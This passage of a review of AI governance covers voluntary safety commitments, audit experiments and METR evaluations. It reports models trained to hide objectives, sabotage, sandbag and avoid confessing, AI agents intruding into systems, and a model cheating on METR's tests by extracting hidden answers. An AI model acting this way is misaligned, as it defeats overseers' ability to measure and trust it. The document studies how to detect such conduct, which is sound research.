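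A company could also deliberately worsen its model's perplexity score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text containing that letter very badly, so it would appear further from the limit than its capabilities warrant. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, but prefer other proposals. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would limit compute directly or delay deployment. He argues that under a limit on trained models, companies can keep accumulating better methods, which could be used when someone lifts the limit or steals the methods.

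An outside body could deal with some of the cheating by keeping the test texts secret and running the base model on them itself. It would need to see the model's probabilities on the company's servers and confirm that the model it was testing was the company's latest. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit. Kaplan suggests that third-party auditors working inside the laboratories should verify the figures.

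## Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

If developers agreed among themselves to limit perplexity, that would be another voluntary promise, so their record on earlier ones matters. Researchers have scored that record several times, almost always using documents the companies chose to publish. Companies score well on promises that require little of them or please customers, and badly on security and outside checks. Four leading developers have also loosened the most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

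### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had signed by July 2024. The promises cover eight subjects, including outside testing, the protection of model weights and the labelling of AI-made images and audio. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

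The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 23% (17% in the paper's abstract, which counts Palantir as a zero). Only half of the companies showed that outsiders had tested their models by attacking them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave a government non-public information, under agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. Companies scored highest on labelling, averaging 92%, but half of them made no image or audio models and so had little to label. The other half averaged 84%.

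A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that keeps its excellent security secret gets the same score as one with no security. A point can also be weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

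The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

Some companies have published accounts of how they complied, and the researchers disputed parts of them. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the rewards cover its AI systems.

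### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was to set the thresholds above which the company would consider risks intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

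Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research non-profit SaferAI, names six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The paper on China counts eight. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which also signed but are not among the twelve.

SaferAI then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 (whose framework SaferAI had helped write) 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have raised their scores substantially without inventing anything new.

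The frameworks were especially weak on how much risk the company would accept, where every company scored below 25%. The most telling result for external oversight may be that all twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report without interference or suppression.

SaferAI checked only whether a commitment was in the document, not whether it was a good one or whether the company kept it. A company could set its danger threshold far too high and still get the points. Outsiders could see that xAI broke its commitment to share test results, because it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month later, no longer contained them.

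### Promises that change after publication

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and tracked each commitment. Of the 306 commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Counting the 173 entirely new commitments as changes too lowers that share to just under half.

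Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each change. In 64% of cases the account left out the commitment, the direction of the change, or both, and in 30% it did not mention even the type of commitment. Companies were less open about weakening commitments (70% of changes not fully identified) than about strengthening them (52%). For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

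Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Language models did most of the initial coding and all of the independent checks, and their answers often differed on whether a change had been fully or only partly announced. All the models were made by Anthropic, whose own frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the figures on openness. The finding that most revised commitments became weaker is more reliable, because different models gave similar results.

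The study also provides early evidence about California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. Companies did not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. The comparison also covers only what the frameworks say, not whether companies follow them. But it points to a gap in the law, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. The gap matters more now that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, since the company can lower that risk by promising less.

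### Transparency in general

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners publish a broader yearly score that isn't tied to any particular promise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

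Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Outsiders would need the missing compute figures to tell whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from harder questions, which the researchers introduced in 2025, but companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

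IBM's results show that a high transparency score is weak evidence that a company keeps its promises. IBM was the most transparent company in the index, but it scored only 53% on the White House promises and never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. Transparency scores also depend on effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled its answers.

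### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practice as a whole. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew well, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud received D−, and DeepSeek failed. The table shows the other companies' grades beside the two earlier sets of scores. The percentages in the first two columns measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable.

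| Company | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Overall practice, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
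| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The weakest area was "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to internal use, said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

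Most seriously, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits. Anthropic's policy now commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause quoted above, which makes no exception for competitors.

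The companies can argue that if one developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. But the companies made the pledge when the same argument was already available.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. The institute campaigns for restraint in AI development, and companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. They get credit on another for answering the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine companies did. A company could reasonably reject both as measures of safety, but these two indicators can't explain why a company failed in most of the six areas.

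### Confidential work and internal audits

A company with a low score can object that scorers reward publicity and miss confidential work, and the scorers largely agree. The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and SaferAI accepts that it may underrate companies that do more than they publish. The objection is weaker where a competitor has already disclosed something similar. Each question about the security of model weights was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

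The scores may also overstate how well companies keep their promises, because the scorers mostly have to trust what companies publish. None of these studies tests whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. OpenAI ranked first on the White House promises, and its agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic has the best grade in the safety index and has reported four intrusions by its own models. Even a count of incidents wouldn't settle which companies cause less harm, because companies that look for incidents and disclose them will seem to have more.

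An internal audit function could examine the confidential work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it examines don't control its findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have one. In AI, such a team could work at three levels:

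- **Models:** whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect a model's real behaviour, and whether its filters hold up under attack. These audits are the most expensive and go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around the filters.
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily operation.
- **Governance:** whether safety committees and release decisions work as the company's policies say, including who can override them.

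An audit of systems might have helped OpenAI understand the Hugging Face break-in sooner. It could also test the security of model weights without publishing anything a thief could use.

The main trade-off in choosing auditors is between access and independence. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but the company controls their careers. An outside firm is more independent but adds to the security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in specialists and limits what each of them can see. They also favour auditing some things more often than others. They estimate that major releases are about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit alone would come too late for many decisions.

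Few companies had an internal audit team when SaferAI assessed their frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft's scored highest, at 50%.

Even a good internal audit doesn't replace an outside check. Its findings go to the board, which answers to the company's owners and may decide that a risk to other people is worth taking. The public and the regulator may never see the report, and they can't tell from outside whether the audit team is strict or lenient. An outside auditor can find out by repeating a sample of the team's work. Building on that work would also make the outside audit cheaper. The White House accord asks companies for both kinds of audit, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that no standardised external audits existed to check whether developers follow their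 frameworks.

### Promises kept without a law

Supporters of self-regulation can point to some real achievements. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all twelve frameworks by March 2025, before the EU's duties or any American state law on frontier models took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers examine their models under voluntary agreements. In 2024, 14 companies wrote transparency reports at the Stanford team's request. They published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. No law required any of this, and a statute drafted in 2023 might have required less useful documents.

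The promises that companies kept were easy to keep or served their own interests. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments described what their models can do, which also advertises the models. A framework is easy to publish and can reassure customers, employees and legislators. A pause could make a company lose its lead, and the four developers loosened that pledge before anyone could hold them to it. Voluntary promises therefore seem to work for disclosure and easy precautions, at least while outsiders keep asking, but they are a poor basis for measures that would set a company back when competition is close.

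Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would take little work, and the EU's AI Office could start checking at once, because companies that sign the Code of Practice already have to send it each new version. The requirement would expose weakened promises but not prevent them, so a pledge to pause would still need a legal minimum that the company can't rewrite.

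## Experiments on how audits work and what auditors need

After an audit of a real company, nobody knows what the auditor missed. Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in an AI model, or by measuring a factory's pollution a second time, and then counting how often the auditors report the truth. They can also vary the audit's conditions, such as how much of a model the auditor may examine or who chooses and pays the auditor, to see which changes help.

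### What access, data and computing power are worth

Auditors tend to ask for deeper access to models, and companies tend to resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared what an auditor gains from deeper access with what it gains from more data and computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work. They varied how much of the audited model's internal workings the probe received, how many queries it learned from, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times.

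A neural network calculates its output in a series of steps called layers. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that output. Further levels added the values computed in the hidden layers, from the last one back towards the input.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of unfairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor who sees enough of the model's outputs can estimate both averages directly.

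In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. A probe that received only the final prediction did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction helped, as did access to the first and last hidden layers, but the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the query that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

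#### Detecting lies

The remaining task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

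Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

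An auditor without access to the hidden layers can raise its score from about 0.73 to 0.90 by collecting 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. An auditor with access to one hidden layer scores 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. At 0.98, the probe puts one pair in 50 in the wrong order, compared with one in ten at 0.90. Each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

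These scores apply only to the type of lie on which the researchers trained the probe. When they tested the probes on other types, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with all the data and all the layers. At 0.67, a probe ranks one pair in three wrongly. On one type, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor of a new model can't know in advance which type of lie to train for, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure for an open-ended search.

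Even a much better detector would need a person to check the replies it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and one reply in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 replies, it will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so about 92% of the replies it flags will be honest.

#### Bargaining with an exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues say two resources have an "exchange rate" if an auditor can give up some of one and reach the same accuracy with more of the other. A regulator could use such rates to decide which resources to insist on and which to concede.

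In the fairness audit, a regulator could trade access to the model's internals for a generous number of queries and lose almost nothing. It could then let many independent auditors test the model remotely instead of relying on a few people inside the company. In the audit for substituted answers, no number of extra queries can make up for seeing only the final prediction, so the regulator should refuse that trade. In the audit for lies, 30 times as many transcripts helped slightly less on average than access to one hidden layer. The regulator should insist on that layer, but for this purpose it could let the company keep the others private.

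A regulator couldn't copy these rates into a rule, partly because results varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. More data could make up for missing hidden layers on Mistral's model, though not on average. Measuring the rate also requires full access to the model, so for closed models a regulator would need the company's help or would have to assume that an open model behaves similarly. The published trade-off curves show only the best of the 64 runs for each combination, and an auditor who didn't already know the answers couldn't have identified those runs.

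"Computing power" also has a narrow meaning here. It refers only to the size of the probe, so the finding that it matters little for detecting lies doesn't apply to an auditor who wants to run thousands of long tests with AI agents. The researchers also didn't test whether it helps to train the model further, search its training data or read the company's documents.

### Searching for a planted fault

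Auditors of a new model often have to find out whether anything is wrong, not just check for a known problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective that involved exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, including one with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only send queries to the model, failed.

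The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it rests on one team's failure. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered, and its members may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start again from the same point. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator that could talk to the model, read its internals and search its training data found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early guess. When many copies ran in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools for interpreting the model's internals and searching the training data were both key. But the researchers had used the same game to develop the investigator, which may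 have made it look better than it would on a new problem.

#### What the follow-up work of 2026 found

An experiment on one model with one secret provides little evidence about which tools auditors need. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or habitually criticising AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess.

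An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and could make up to ten guesses per run. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best set. The three best sets were all black-box. In the best one, a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

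Tools for reading the model's internals did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average lowered it slightly on those trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of the failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simpler plain-text tool, the investigator never used it. In another case, the model being investigated had a habit of cheating on programming tests. An interpretability tool correctly identified features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025,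 so a stronger model or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence.

The result contradicts the earlier game less than it seems to, because none of the 13 sets included a search of the training data, which had been important in finding the hidden objective. The black-box tools also require more control than a customer normally gets in a chat window. The investigator could write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format. An agreement that promises an auditor "query access" should therefore list these functions, since a company could otherwise leave them out without breaking the agreement.

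Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) presents one method that compares the two versions' weights and another that needs only their output probabilities. Both methods require the company to give the auditor the earlier version as well as the finished one.

#### Models that sabotage or hold back

Auditors do best when the model makes little effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then read the reports and selected transcripts, and within two hours correctly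 judged which of the five were saboteurs.

Working alone, the AI auditor singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the clear cases were lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. An outside auditor who receives only a company's average scores could miss a dangerous model for the same reason, so the right to read the underlying transcripts is worth negotiating for. The human auditor was an Anthropic employee, and the models misbehaved mainly in work that resembled the company's own. To build equally realistic tests, an outsider would need to know how staff use the models.

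A harder case is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged under certain conditions. The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internals, but classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

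The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both underperforming models to their full ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon needs to measure what the model can do, and may not need to know why it did worse before. This is a good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on chosen examples. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the tested models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that performance might be harder to restore in a model that holds back because of its own goals.

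### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than the ability to send queries to a system. An auditor with only that access may find faults but can't show that there are none, and can't test the system's filters separately from the model behind them. A company that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

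With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, so software can search for harmful inputs directly instead of by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models were first developed as white-box attacks on open ones. They also expect interpretability tools to give stronger assurance. For example, if an auditor found nothing inside a model that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, they could be more confident that it doesn't flatter people according to their politics.

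The experiments support parts of this case much better than others. As Casper and colleagues predicted, fine-tuning brought out abilities that questioning had missed. Detecting substituted answers also required access to the model's internals. But the fairness audit hardly needed that access, and in *AuditBench* the interpretability tools found fewer hidden behaviours than well-organised questioning did. None of the experiments tested whether an auditor could use a model's internals to show that a fault was absent, which would be the most valuable use of white-box access.

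*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, also lists its advantages. The method works regardless of the model's design, and the results reflect how the system will behave in practice. The second advantage holds only if the company runs the declared model on the auditor's queries and the model doesn't behave differently during tests. In the 2026 experiment on substituted answers, which shares a co-author, Sarah Cen, with that paper, an auditor who saw only the final predictions couldn't detect the deception at all.

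On this evidence, an auditor with limited bargaining power should first ask for permission to fine-tune the model, control over the conversation format, a search of the training data, and proof that the answers come from the right model. Unrestricted access to the weights would allow most of this, but an auditor can get these things in ways that reveal less.

### Access without exposing secrets

One way to let auditors study a model without giving them its weights is a research interface through which they run programs on the company's servers. The programs can read the model's internals or train a copy of it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Commercial services already offer a small part of it. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

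Such an interface needs careful design to keep the weights secret. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but certain products of weights and internal values may reveal far more. Companies will therefore have valid objections to some requests and may be tempted to invent objections to others. Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling these disputes. If the company settled them itself, it could cite security to block any test it disliked.

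In another arrangement, the company gives auditors a mock model and mock data to use freely. Auditors write and debug their tests on these, then submit the finished tests to run on the real system. This suits tests that can be specified in advance better than open-ended investigations, in which auditors choose each question based on what they have just found. A secure room at the company's offices is better for those investigations, because auditors can explore the real model there without taking a copy away.

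Contracts can reduce the remaining risk by imposing confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that learns the exact questions can train its model on them. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne therefore argued in a 2025 paper that effective outside evaluation requires privacy for both sides. A secure room on the company's premises may protect the model very well but do little to protect the tests, unless the auditors control the machine that holds the questions.

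#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could let a company prove a fact about a model without showing the model to anyone. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but it wouldn't match if the company changed them. The company then runs a calculation the auditor requested and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the auditor confirm that the company ran exactly that calculation on the committed weights.

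This would solve the problem of substituted answers, because the company could prove that its reply came from the committed model without the auditor needing to see any hidden layers. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. In their scheme, a company can also prove that it trained the model on a particular committed dataset, and then answer questions about that dataset without publishing it.

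The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated their scheme on models much smaller than those of frontier developers. A proof also shows only that the company performed the calculation correctly, not that the auditor chose a good test or that the committed model is the one that employees and customers use. Someone would have to check which model is in use separately, for example by requiring proofs for a random sample of ordinary replies.

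### Choosing and paying the auditor

Good access achieves little if auditors have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. The best evidence on this comes from a trial with factories in Gujarat, India, run with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm that they chose and paid. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could bar any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

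The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
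- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

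At the plants in the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

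Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

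The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they had a separate effect. The researchers doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without backchecks, for instance, an auditor could simply keep the higher fee or share it with the plant.

#### How far this carries over to AI companies

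AI companies that hire their own auditors create the same conflict of interest. Gujarat's old system shows that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not overcome it. The FRONTIER Act carries this risk because companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

The small number of AI companies and qualified auditors makes these methods harder to apply. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few auditors understand frontier models, and random assignment achieves little if only two or three firms are qualified. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so if each were audited yearly, backchecking a fifth of the audits would mean about one backcheck a year. It would be better to repeat part of every audit. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as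 one surely would with an AI developer. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

A bigger difference is that pollution is much easier to measure. An engineer can return to the same pipe a week later, take a second reading, and compare both with the legal limit. A second AI auditor might disagree with the first even if both are honest, because the question is hard. The auditors in the sandbagging contest had every reason to be accurate and were still wrong about most of the models. If a regulator can't tell which auditor is right, it can't base their pay on accuracy.

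Planted faults could help solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could do the same by giving auditors some models with hidden behaviours, as researchers do in auditing games, and basing the auditors' pay or licences partly on how many of those behaviours they find. This would test skill as well as honesty. The regulator would have to keep creating new models, because auditors would soon learn to recognise published ones such as those in *AuditBench*. The scheme could also reward the wrong skills if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones.

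Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour only because the regulator could act on them. The White House accord has no penalties, so a company could ignore an auditor's findings even if the auditor were randomly assigned and centrally paid.

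## Case reports of outside assessors inside AI companies

Outside such experiments, the evidence on how auditing works at AI companies consists of case reports on what a company let the assessors see, what they concluded, and who could change their text. METR carried out most of the assessments below. All the companies took part voluntarily, so these cases can't show what an assessor would find at a company that didn't want to be assessed.

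### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test a system, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly what that system can do or tends to do | The best current practice |
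| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with moderate confidence | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take few assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same, with high confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive them | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

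Some conditions apply at every level. Auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope when they find something that warrants it. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Because a company can change its models within days, auditors should list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The public may get a redacted report, but the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator should get the full version.

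Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some of the assessors helped write its scale. Brundage and colleagues published the paper before most of these cases took place and did not grade them, so placing the cases on the scale takes some judgement.

### Testing a model before release

METR's oldest kind of work is testing a single model, usually shortly before its release. METR lists 15 such evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could examine without needing permission.

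METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, was done under typical terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text before publication. OpenAI let METR query the finished model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and a version that showed its raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire.

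METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and over 270 hours, beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, if it counted the cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It concluded, partly from test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

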